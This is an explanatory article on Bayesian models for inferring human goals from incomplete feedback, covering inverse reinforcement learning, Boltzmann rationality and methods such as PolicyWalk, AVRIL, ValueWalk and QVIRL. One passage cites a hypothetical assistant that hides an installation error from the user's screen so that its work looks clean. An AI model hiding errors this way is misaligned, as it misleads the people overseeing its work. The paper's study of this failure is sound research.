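# Inferring human intentions from incomplete feedback with Bayesian models

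## What is inferred, and from what

Bayesian inference of human intentions is a family of methods for working out what a person wants from what they do, say or leave undone. These methods assign a probability to each of many possible goals and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in. Researchers in machine learning and economics developed them largely separately. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, adopted them because people rarely state their goals in full.

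A request to an AI assistant for a picture of a family having breakfast leaves many details open, such as what the family is eating and what wood the table is made of. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. Which details matter depends on the picture's purpose, which the request doesn't state. The table probably matters more than the food in a furniture catalogue, the food probably matters more in a cereal advertisement, and neither may matter much on a greeting card. When Pranav M R and colleagues removed details from complete image descriptions and had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, fill them in without asking questions, it recovered only 14.8% of them. A larger model might guess better, but no model can infer the wood of the table from a request that gives no clue to it.

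Researchers also leave information out of their questions. For *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a system that searches the literature and writes a report with citations. In 176 of 203 pairs of first and final queries, the final query contained information that the first one lacked. Wen and colleagues kept only conversations in which the user had reworded the question, so this figure doesn't measure how often queries in general are incomplete. The data are more useful for showing what users leave out. The first query lacked limits of time, place, population or field in 45% of the 176 pairs, the right technical term in 37%, and criteria for the answer in 33%.

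### States, actions and rewards

To model hidden goals mathematically, researchers first describe the situation in which the person acts, usually as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $p(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

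The reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation or outcome and stands for what the person wants. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The Q-value connects the two. It is the total future reward expected from taking an action now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

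The Q-value of an action in a given state is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of acting optimally afterward, averaged over the states the action may lead to. An optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q-value in every state.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a room where a person called Alice wants to reach a door and a breakable vase stands in the way. Suppose, for illustration, that reaching the door has a reward of 10, breaking the vase has a penalty of $c$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The straight route takes two steps, and the first one breaks the vase, so stepping forward has a Q-value of $-c + 0.9 \times 10 = 9 - c$. The way round takes four steps, so stepping aside has a Q-value of $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$. Someone indifferent to vases walks straight ahead, but the detour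 is better once $c$ exceeds 1.71.

### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng treated it formally in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The paper describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of "extracting a reward function given observed, optimal behavior" in a Markov decision process (MDP). The observer must find a reward function that explains the person's behavior, given the rest of the MDP and either the person's whole policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, if an observer sees Alice walk round the vase and assumes that she acts optimally for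 a reward of the form above, the observer can conclude that $c$ is at least 1.71.

One reason to infer Alice's rewards instead of copying her actions is that rewards transfer to new circumstances better than policies do, an argument that Arora and Doshi (2018) attribute to Russell in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If someone moves the vase a metre to the left, a machine that has memorised Alice's steps may walk into it, while a machine that has learned how bad it is to break the vase can plan another route. Russell also hoped for computational models of human and animal behaviour, where nobody can write the reward down in advance.

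Economists began estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices in the 1980s, using methods called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this work and inverse reinforcement learning have led to closely related formulas. The largest published real-world application they know of inferred Google Maps users' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a reward function with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

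The main difficulty is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. Alice takes the same detour whether the vase is worth 2 or 2,000. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, since every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell used a heuristic to pick one reward function from the set, preferring one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. A Bayesian model instead keeps the whole set and assigns probabilities to the reward functions in it.

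### Bayes' rule and the human model

Write $D$ for the evidence and $r$ for a candidate reward function. Bayes' rule then reads

$$P(r \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(D \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

The prior $P(r)$ is the belief in $r$ before the evidence. The likelihood $P(D \mid r)$ is the probability of the evidence if $r$ were what the person wanted. The posterior $P(r \mid D)$ is the belief that results from combining them. The denominator sums over the hypothesis space, the set of candidate reward functions, so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

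Most of the difficulty sits in the likelihood. For a recorded trajectory it is a product over time steps:

$$P(D \mid r) = \prod_t \pi_r(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The transition probabilities describe the world and are the same for every candidate $r$, so they cancel when Bayes' rule divides the product for one $r$ by the sum of the products for all of them. This leaves $\pi_r$, the policy that a person with reward function $r$ would follow. The designer has to assume this policy, because the recordings only show what the person did with the wishes they actually had. This assumed link from what a person wants to what they do or say is the human model. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it a behavioural model and define it as a function from reward functions to policies. The simplest choice is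 strict optimality, but it gives a goal probability zero if the person has made even one mistake in pursuing it. Many methods therefore assume some form of noisy optimality, most commonly Boltzmann rationality, in which better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen.

The assistant's inference from a click depends on how it assumes users choose. Suppose the assistant with the breakfast request gives probability 0.3 to the furniture catalogue and 0.7 to the greeting card. It shows the user two drafts, and the user clicks on the first, in which the table fills the foreground. If the assistant assumes users compare drafts carefully, it might expect a catalogue maker to choose this one 90% of the time and a card maker 20% of the time. The posterior probability of the catalogue is then $0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14)$, or about 0.66, so the catalogue becomes more likely than the card. If it assumes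 users are in a hurry and click on whatever comes first, both likelihoods are 1 and the probability of the catalogue stays at 0.3, so the card remains more likely.

Inference can fail because the true reward function is not identifiable or because the model is misspecified. The true reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. Alice's detour does not identify hers, because however often she repeats it, the value of the vase could be anything above 1.71. A correct posterior stays spread over that range, which includes the true value. Misspecification means that the human model or the hypothesis space does not contain the truth, and it can make the posterior narrow and wrong. For example, Alice may not care about the vase at all and may walk round it because the floor in front of it is wet. If no reward function in the hypothesis space accounts for wet floors, every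 further detour makes the system more certain that she values the vase.

### Four ways in which feedback is incomplete

Demonstrations are often a poor way to communicate. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues point out that it is much easier to ask for coffee every morning at eight than to make it yourself at that time for several days while a machine watches. Requests, comparisons, ratings and corrections can all be used in Bayes' rule, each with its own likelihood. All of them can be incomplete, and the remedy depends on how they are incomplete.

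Feedback can be incomplete because there is little of it. Arora and Doshi describe a self-driving car that learns to merge into a congested motorway from recordings of human drivers at entry ramps. The recordings cover some combinations of speed, gap and traffic but miss many others, and a handful of merges is compatible with many different trade-offs between safety and speed. In this case, more data of the same kind helps until the only trade-offs left are ones that such data cannot distinguish.

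Feedback may also cover only some aspects of the task. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice asks a household robot to go to the purple door but forgets to add that it should not break the vase on the way. Repeating the instruction would not tell the robot about the vase. The breakfast request is incomplete in the same way. In both cases, evidence about the part that the person left out would help.

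In other cases the person sees only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant that installs graphics software by typing commands. Something fails in each of two attempts, but in one the assistant redirects the error message so it never appears on the screen. A person comparing the two screens may well prefer the clean one, based on what they believe happened. A system that assumes the person saw everything will infer that they prefer hidden errors to visible ones. More comparisons of the same screens would only reinforce this mistake, so the likelihood has to include what the person could see and how they would interpret it.

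Finally, there may be no feedback at all. Shah and colleagues observe that people have usually been acting in a place before a robot arrives, so the state of the place is evidence of what they want. An unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that someone has been walking round it. A basket of apples beside an apple tree suggests that someone wants apples picked. To calculate the likelihood of the state it finds, the robot adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there, under each candidate reward function. The method needs strong assumptions. In their experiments, the robot knew exactly how the environment worked, and the researchers had chosen by hand the features that a reward could depend on.

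### Why keep a distribution

Alignment researchers who favour the Bayesian approach want a system to keep the whole probability distribution over goals, not just the most probable goal, because a system that represents its uncertainty can ask, hold back or accept correction. In the room example, suppose the robot gives 90% probability to the vase being worthless and 10% to a penalty of 50 for breaking it. If it acts on the most probable goal alone, it walks straight ahead and expects a return of 9. If it weighs both hypotheses, it expects $9 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ from the straight route and 7.29 from the detour, so it takes the detour. If Alice is within earshot, asking her may be better still, since her answer would settle which route to take. If she shouts "stop", the robot can use the shout as evidence about whether the vase matters, whereas a robot with one fixed goal has no probabilities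 to update.

This motivates the approach but is not an established result. The robot goes around the vase only because its hypothesis space included, with reasonable probability, the hypothesis that breaking the vase is bad. If the designer had left that hypothesis out, the same calculation would have sent the robot through the vase with full confidence.

A study of current assistants gives this motivation some support. Wen and colleagues gave three research agents benchmark questions with key details removed or blurred. Most often the agents answered without any sign that they had noticed a gap. When they did notice one, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking. The citations supported the claims about as well as before, so the reports would still have looked well sourced to a reader, but they met the original need less well. Under three of the four kinds of omission,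 answers based on a stated assumption lost more quality than answers in which the agent had noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the gaps that agents notice are more serious.

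## Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

To apply Bayes' rule to behaviour, a designer needs a prior over reward functions, a human model, and a way to compute the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir supplied all three in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and most later methods modify theirs. They began from the degeneracy that Ng and Russell had described. In their opening example, an expert (the person whose behaviour the system observes) keeps returning to a state that leads at random to one of two others. The expert may value the state itself or either of the states it leads to. Because the behaviour fits all three explanations, Ramachandran and Amir argued that inference should produce a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single answer.

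### The likelihood of a choice

As usual in IRL, the system is given every part of the decision process except the reward function, which in this version depends only on the state. It also has a record $D$ of the expert's choices, each consisting of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ taken there.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise total reward, which excludes someone who tries odd actions just to see what happens. They also assume that the expert's policy is stationary, meaning it doesn't change over time or in response to earlier events. The probability of the whole record of the expert's choices is then the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. The record can consist of isolated choices from different occasions.

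The expert need not succeed every time. The human model is Boltzmann rationality, in which the Q-values under a candidate reward function $r$ measure how good each action is:

$$P(a \mid s, r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_r(s,a))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q_r(s,b))}$$

The sum runs over all actions available in the state, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. This formula is called the Boltzmann likelihood, after a distribution of the same form in physics. It depends only on differences between Q-values. If one action's Q-value is one point higher than another's, the expert is 2.7 times as likely to choose it when $\beta = 1$, and 20 times as likely when $\beta = 3$. At $\beta = 0$ the expert chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability that the expert chooses an optimal action approaches 1.

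The formula makes cheap mistakes common and expensive ones rare, although real people also make some expensive mistakes quite predictably. It also ties $\beta$ to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward changes the expert's behaviour in exactly the same way as doubling $\beta$. Designers therefore usually fix $\beta$ in advance. The posterior is then

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(r) \prod_i \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_r(s_i,a_i))}{\sum_b \exp(\beta\, Q_r(s_i,b))}$$

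### A worked example with three goals

Suppose a person at a fork can go left or right. Goal A is on the left, goal B is on the right, and both paths lead equally well to goal C. The Q-values of going left and right are (2, 0) for goal A, (0, 2) for goal B and (1, 1) for goal C, and each goal has a prior probability of one third.

With $\beta = 1$, someone who wants A goes left with probability $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.881$. The probability is 0.119 for B and 0.5 for C. Because the priors are equal, dividing each probability by their sum, 1.5, gives the posterior after one step to the left: 0.587 for A, 0.079 for B and 0.333 for C. If the person comes back to the fork and goes left again, we square each likelihood and divide by the new sum. The table also includes the case in which the person goes left once and right once.

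| Observed choices | β | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 1 | 0.587 | 0.079 | 0.333 |
| left, left | 1 | 0.746 | 0.014 | 0.240 |
| left, right | 1 | 0.228 | 0.228 | 0.543 |
| left | 3 | 0.665 | 0.002 | 0.333 |
| left, left | 3 | 0.799 | 0.000 | 0.201 |
| left, right | 3 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.981 |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 3 nearly eliminates goal B after one step to the left, because that step would be a bad mistake for someone who wanted B. It does much less to separate A from C. Someone who wants C goes left half the time whatever $\beta$ is, so each step to the left can at most double the odds of A against C. The probability of A after two steps to the left therefore cannot exceed 0.8 for any $\beta$.

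The choice of $\beta$ matters most when the evidence conflicts. After one step each way, a system with $\beta = 1$ still assigns a probability of 0.46 to the person wanting A or B and having slipped once. With $\beta = 3$, a slip is so unlikely that the system assigns a probability of 0.98 to the person wanting C. If the person wanted A and took a wrong turn, the system with $\beta = 3$ would be confidently wrong because it assumes the person makes fewer mistakes.

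### Choosing a prior

The example has three candidate goals, but a reward function over $N$ states is a list of $N$ numbers, and the prior has to cover all such lists. When there is no other information, Ramachandran and Amir draw the reward of each state independently from the same distribution. They suggest different distributions for different problems:

- A uniform distribution between $-R_{max}$ and $R_{max}$ suits a designer who knows nothing about the rewards except their range.
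- A Gaussian or Laplace distribution around zero suits problems in which most states hardly matter. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails, so it favours reward functions with many values near zero and a few large ones.
- A Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range suits planning problems, in which a few states are goals with high rewards and the rest have low ones.

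These priors connect the Bayesian method to the older one. If the expert's policy is optimal and the system knows all of it, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, so their heuristic amounts to an implicit prior.

A prior can also link the rewards of different states. Ramachandran and Amir generated adventure games in which a player explores a dungeon for treasure. Once the player has the treasure, it no longer matters whether a door is locked, so states that differ only in the door should have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir expressed this with an Ising prior, a model from the physics of magnets in which neighbouring sites influence each other. The inferred rewards were closer to the true ones with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian prior.

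### Inverse planning in cognitive science

Cognitive scientists arrived at almost the same model while studying how people infer what others want by watching them. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) described this inference as inverting a model of how someone plans, two years before Ramachandran and Amir's paper. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) then compared the model's predictions with people's judgements.

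In their first experiment, 16 participants watched short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They were told that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were relative to it. In the model, every step has a negative reward until the dot reaches its goal, the dot chooses steps by the Boltzmann formula, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each goal.

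Baker and colleagues tried several priors. In one version the dot keeps a single goal, in another it can change its goal along the way, and in a third it may visit a subgoal first. They also tested a simple rule based only on the dot's latest move. The version with changing goals matched people's ratings best, with $\beta = 2$ and a 25% chance of a new goal after each step.

One comparison shows how closely the participants' reasoning resembled planning in reverse. In two of the mazes, a dot takes the same route around the end of a wall, but in one maze a gap in the wall offers a shortcut to goal B. Participants who saw the gap gave B a lower probability while the dot was still going round the wall, because the dot had not taken the shortcut.

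These results support the idea that observers interpret simple movements roughly as the model does. They don't test whether people's own choices follow the Boltzmann formula, because the researchers designed the dots' paths.

### Acting on the posterior

Ramachandran and Amir prove that a system with a posterior over reward functions can act for the person by averaging the functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and planning as if the average were the true reward function. In the vase example, a 10% chance that the penalty for breaking the vase is 50 gives a mean penalty of 5. Planning with that penalty gives the straight route a value of 4, the same as weighing the two hypotheses separately.

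For the proof, treat $r$ as a list with one reward per state. Let $V^\pi(r)$ be the list of total discounted rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns from each starting state, and let $T^\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under $\pi$. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the states that follow, so

$$V^\pi(r) = r + \gamma\, T^\pi V^\pi(r), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad V^\pi(r) = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1} r$$

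For a fixed policy the value is a linear function of the rewards. The average of a linear function is the function of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}[V^\pi(r)] = (I - \gamma T^\pi)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[r] = V^\pi(\mathbb{E}[r])$$

The expected value of a policy is thus its value under the mean reward, so the optimal policy for the mean reward maximises expected value from every starting state. The policy loss $V^*(r) - V^\pi(r)$ is the amount by which $\pi$ falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. Since $V^*(r)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy with the highest expected value also has the lowest expected loss.

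Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every $p$-norm, a family of ways to combine the losses from different starting states into one number. The argument proves it for the loss from any single starting state and for sums and averages of these losses, but not, for example, for the largest loss across starting states. The largest loss depends on which losses occur together under the same reward function, and averaging the rewards removes this information.

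The theorem also assumes that the system will learn nothing more about the reward while it acts. In the three-goal example with $\beta = 1$, suppose the system has seen one step to the left and must now choose a direction on the person's behalf. The expected value is $2 \times 0.587 + 0.333 = 1.51$ for left and 0.49 for right, so left is better. But if the system first learned which goal was right, it would receive 2 for A or B and 1 for C, which averages 1.67. Asking the person could therefore raise the expected reward by up to 0.16. A planner that receives only the mean reward function cannot calculate this gain, so it would never give up any reward to ask.

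### PolicyWalk

The posterior over three goals takes a few lines of arithmetic, but a problem with hundreds of states has infinitely many possible reward functions, and the posterior mean has no simple formula. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the space of reward functions that spends more time where the posterior probability is higher. The average of the points along the walk approximates the posterior mean.

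Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward functions:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Pick a neighbouring reward function at random, and compute the Q-values of the current policy under it.
3. If some action is now better than the one the policy prescribes, update the policy. The new optimal policy usually differs little from the old one, so a few rounds of improvement are enough.
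4. Compare the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions. If the new one is more probable, move to it. If it is, say, half as probable, move to it with probability one half.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Step 4 uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule cancels. Ramachandran and Amir also drop the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, which is the sum of $\exp(\beta Q_r(s,b))$ over all actions $b$. This sum does not cancel, because it depends on the reward function. Their formula for the posterior combines these sums into a single constant, which the sampler ignores, leaving only the product of the exponentials $\exp(\beta Q_r(s_i,a_i))$ as the likelihood.

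In the three-goal example, the raw exponentials after one step to the left give probabilities of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245 instead of 0.587, 0.079 and 0.333. The error would be much larger if both paths to goal C had a Q-value of 5 instead of 1. A person pursuing C would still be indifferent between left and right, so the correct posterior wouldn't change, but the raw exponentials would give C a probability of 0.95. Without the division, the method favours reward functions under which every available action has a high Q-value. *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2011) divides by the sum over actions, and later methods generally do the same.

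Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk comes within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior in $O(N^2 \log 1/\varepsilon)$ steps, so the number of steps grows only with the square of the number of states, $N$. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to $1/N$. They argue that this is hardly a restriction, because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards doesn't change the optimal policy.

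That argument leaves out the link between $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. If rewards shrink while $\beta$ stays the same, the modeled expert chooses almost at random, and each observation provides very little information about the goal. If $\beta$ grows to compensate, a term in the proof that was constant grows with $N$, and the bound becomes exponential in the number of states. The guarantee therefore covers only cases in which each choice carries little information. It also bounds only the number of steps, not the computation needed to plan within each step.

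The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Ramachandran and Amir generated random decision processes with 10 to 1,000 states and simulated two imperfect experts. One learned its policy by trial and error but stopped before reaching the optimum, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were substantially closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the resulting policies lost less reward. In a process with 16 states, samples from the posterior also resembled the set of reward functions that would have produced the same behaviour. The experts were programs in randomly generated worlds, so the experiments are weak evidence of how well the method works with people.

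### Why computation is the obstacle

The likelihood depends on Q-values, which depend on what happens after the action. Evaluating a single candidate reward function therefore requires solving a planning problem to find how someone with those rewards would best behave from then on. PolicyWalk reduces this work by reusing the previous policy, but it still needs the transition probabilities and has to handle every state separately.

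This shortcut doesn't work for large problems. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that training a neural network to estimate Q-values for one reward function can easily take hours, and that sampling would require thousands of such runs. They also point out that the bound on PolicyWalk's steps doesn't apply when there are infinitely many states, which is the case whenever a state includes a continuous quantity such as speed or blood pressure.

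### Settling for the most probable reward function

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference reduces computation by looking for the peak of the posterior instead of exploring all of it. Choi and Kim move towards the peak by following the gradient of the posterior. Each step still needs an optimal policy, but the search takes far fewer steps than sampling. They also save each policy with the range of reward functions for which it is optimal, so that they can reuse it whenever the search returns to that range. This made the search 1.5 to 4.2 times faster.

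Choi and Kim argue that the most probable reward function is also a better estimate than the posterior mean. In their example, five states form a chain, with a true reward of 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and zero in between. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps to the left end. The expert always tries to move right. The most probable reward function reproduces the expert's policy, but the posterior mean gives a policy that stays at the left end once there.

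This happens because the prior allows only rewards between 0 and 1 and is nearly flat over that range. Before any evidence, the mean rewards of the two ends are therefore about 0.47 and 0.54. A few observed choices don't move them far apart, and a long and uncertain journey to the right isn't worthwhile if both ends have about the same reward. The theorem about the mean reward still holds, because it concerns the average loss over all the reward functions that the posterior allows, whereas the example has one true reward function, in a corner of the permitted range. The mean is the right choice for someone who trusts the prior, but suspecting that the prior is too vague is a reason to prefer the peak.

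The experiments favour MAP inference, though less uniformly than Choi and Kim suggest. Choi and Kim used grids of 24 × 24 and 32 × 32 cells and gave both methods the same prior and likelihood. With the Gaussian prior they had used to generate the true rewards, MAP inference had a lower loss than the sampled mean in all four settings with results for both. With a uniform prior, it had a lower loss in three of the four, but its reward estimates were further from the truth in all four. If the model were right and the sampling perfect, the mean should have had the lower average loss. However, the likelihood was designed for experts who make mistakes, while the simulated experts made none, and each comparison used only ten data sets.

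The main drawback of MAP inference is that it keeps only the most probable reward function and discards the rest of the posterior, which can be used to check how good a learned policy is. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) give the example of a hospital robot that learns to lift patients by watching people do it. Before relying on the robot, the hospital wants to know how much worse its policy might be than the best one. Brown and Niekum compute this difference, called the policy loss, for each reward function sampled from the posterior, and sort the results. With 1,000 independent samples, the 961st smallest loss is, with 95% confidence, at least as large as the 95th percentile of the loss. If that number is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

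### Learning an approximate posterior

Chan and van der Schaar keep a distribution over rewards but approximate the posterior instead of sampling from it. Their method, AVRIL, uses variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions for the one closest to the posterior. One neural network takes a state and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over its reward. A second network outputs Q-values, so the method doesn't have to solve for them again for each of thousands of candidate reward functions. Training adjusts both networks together so that the Q-values make the expert's choices likely, the rewards stay close to the prior, and the rewards are roughly consistent with the Q-values.

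They applied AVRIL to records of intensive care patients, on whom a system can't experiment to find out what works. It predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics about as well as, or slightly better than, methods that only imitate doctors. The inferred reward for putting a patient on a ventilator rose as the patient's blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense. There was no true reward function to compare with the inferred one, so these results don't show whether the uncertainty estimates were right.

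AVRIL ties its distribution over rewards to a single network of Q-values, a step that Chan and van der Schaar themselves call "theoretically suspect". A Q-value belongs to one particular reward function, so a single network can't represent the Q-values for a whole distribution of reward functions. As a result, AVRIL can make the distribution over rewards much too narrow.

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, use another way to avoid computing Q-values during sampling. They assume that the system has demonstrations from earlier tasks and knows the reward functions for those tasks. The method treats a choice as likely under a candidate reward function if experts with similar reward functions made similar choices. They prove that the posterior concentrates on the true reward function and those equivalent to it as the data grow, and they describe this as the first such guarantee for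 a Bayesian IRL method. The method needs enough earlier tasks with known rewards, which is plausible when doctors write down the aims of a treatment but not in most other settings.

### Working backwards from Q-values

Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to sample from the exact posterior without repeated planning. Going from rewards to Q-values is hard, but going from Q-values to rewards takes only a rearrangement of the equation that defines them:

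$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

In the vase example, suppose stepping forward has a Q-value of −1 and the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for stepping forward must be $-1 - 0.9 \times 10 = -10$, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 10. The algorithm, ValueWalk, therefore walks through the space of Q-values. At each step it computes the likelihood directly from the Q-values, then derives the rewards and uses them to compute the prior. The calculation is also simple enough to yield a gradient, which ValueWalk uses in a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to take long steps towards other probable points instead of short random ones.

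Bajgar and colleagues measured the time per effective sample on grids of three sizes. Successive points on a walk resemble each other, so an effective sample is the number of points that provide as much information as one independent draw. They also added the gradient technique to PolicyWalk to separate the effects of the two improvements.

| States | PolicyWalk | PolicyWalk with gradients | ValueWalk |
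|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.86 s | 0.80 s | 0.20 s |
| 36 | 9.00 s | 4.18 s | 0.71 s |
| 144 | 246.43 s | 18.44 s | 0.77 s |

At 144 states, ValueWalk is 320 times as fast as PolicyWalk. The gradients account for a factor of about 13 and the switch to Q-values for a factor of about 24. Bajgar and colleagues compared the samples on the smallest grid and found no significant difference between the two posteriors, so the speedup didn't reduce accuracy there.

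In the same grid, the expert heads for a corner that ends the task and has a reward of 10. The posterior still allows this reward to be slightly negative if the rewards elsewhere are also negative, because the expert might be going to the corner only to escape them. AVRIL's posterior is far narrower and makes the true rewards of both the goal and a dangerous cell extremely unlikely.

ValueWalk also works with continuous states. In three simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, it reached the expert's level with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL. It needed 2 to 19 hours of computing, while AVRIL needed 1 to 5 minutes.

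### Combining speed and accuracy

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) combined the two approaches. Its method, QVIRL, uses variational inference like AVRIL, but learns a distribution over Q-values and derives the distribution over rewards from that. It also learns how the Q-values vary together. This matters because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change what the expert does there, so the data can determine the differences between Q-values while their overall level remains uncertain. QVIRL uses approximations to gain speed. For example, the equation for the reward contains the largest of several uncertain Q-values. This maximum doesn't follow a normal distribution even if each Q-value does, but QVIRL replaces it with a normal distribution of roughly the right mean and variance.

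Bajgar and colleagues tested the accuracy of the posteriors on 100 random 64-cell grids, with five short demonstrations per grid and ValueWalk as the reference. A 90% interval should contain the true reward in about 90% of the cells. They also planned with each method's mean reward and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is optimal.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
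|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Score of the policy for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

AVRIL's intervals were much too narrow, even though Bajgar and colleagues had tuned its most sensitive setting in its favour. QVIRL came close to the reference on both measures. Outside the Atari games, a training run took 2 to 15 minutes on a single processor core.

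QVIRL is also the first Bayesian IRL method to learn directly from screen pixels. After 20 demonstrations of each game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that produces no distribution, scored 20.0 and 740. Nobody can compute a reference posterior for problems of this size, so the evidence that QVIRL's uncertainty is accurate comes from the small grids.

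A further experiment shows how that uncertainty can change a decision. On a small grid, every cell has a known reward except one, which lies on a shortcut to the goal. The single demonstration is compatible with that cell being good or bad. If the system plans with the mean reward, it takes the shortcut, which has a Q-value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for the longer route. If it instead plans with each reward set two standard deviations below its mean, the value of the shortcut falls to 2.7 and the system takes the longer route.

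In all these tests, the demonstrators were programs that chose actions by the Boltzmann formula, and QVIRL was given the value of $\beta$ they used. The 90.1% therefore measures how well QVIRL computes the posterior when the human model is correct. Bajgar and colleagues also ran QVIRL with wrong values of $\beta$. With few demonstrations, it predicted the best action most accurately when its $\beta$ understated the demonstrator's rationality. Overall, a slight underestimate of $\beta$ did less harm than an overestimate.

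## How comparisons, corrections, stated goals and silence count as evidence

The methods so far learn from recorded actions, which the system can score under any candidate reward function. It can't directly score a click on one of two drafts, a push against a robot's arm or the sentence "avoid the rug", because the reward function scores only what the robot does. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options and translate every option into robot behaviour, which the reward function can score.

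Write $C$ for the set of options and $\psi(c)$ for the trajectory, or the probability distribution over trajectories, that option $c$ stands for. A person with reward function $r$ then chooses $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c')}[r(\xi)]\right)}$$

where $r(\xi)$ is the total reward of trajectory $\xi$. This is the Boltzmann likelihood with whole trajectories in place of single actions. The types of feedback differ in their options and in what the options stand for:

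| Feedback | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | every trajectory the person could have performed | that trajectory |
| Comparison | the two trajectories on show | that trajectory |
| Correction | every push the person could have given | the robot's planned trajectory, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Off switch | press it or leave it alone | press: stand still from now on; leave: carry on as planned |
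| Instruction | every instruction the robot can interpret | a random trajectory among those that fit the instruction |
| Praise or criticism | praise or criticise | praise: what the robot did; criticism: what the person had expected |

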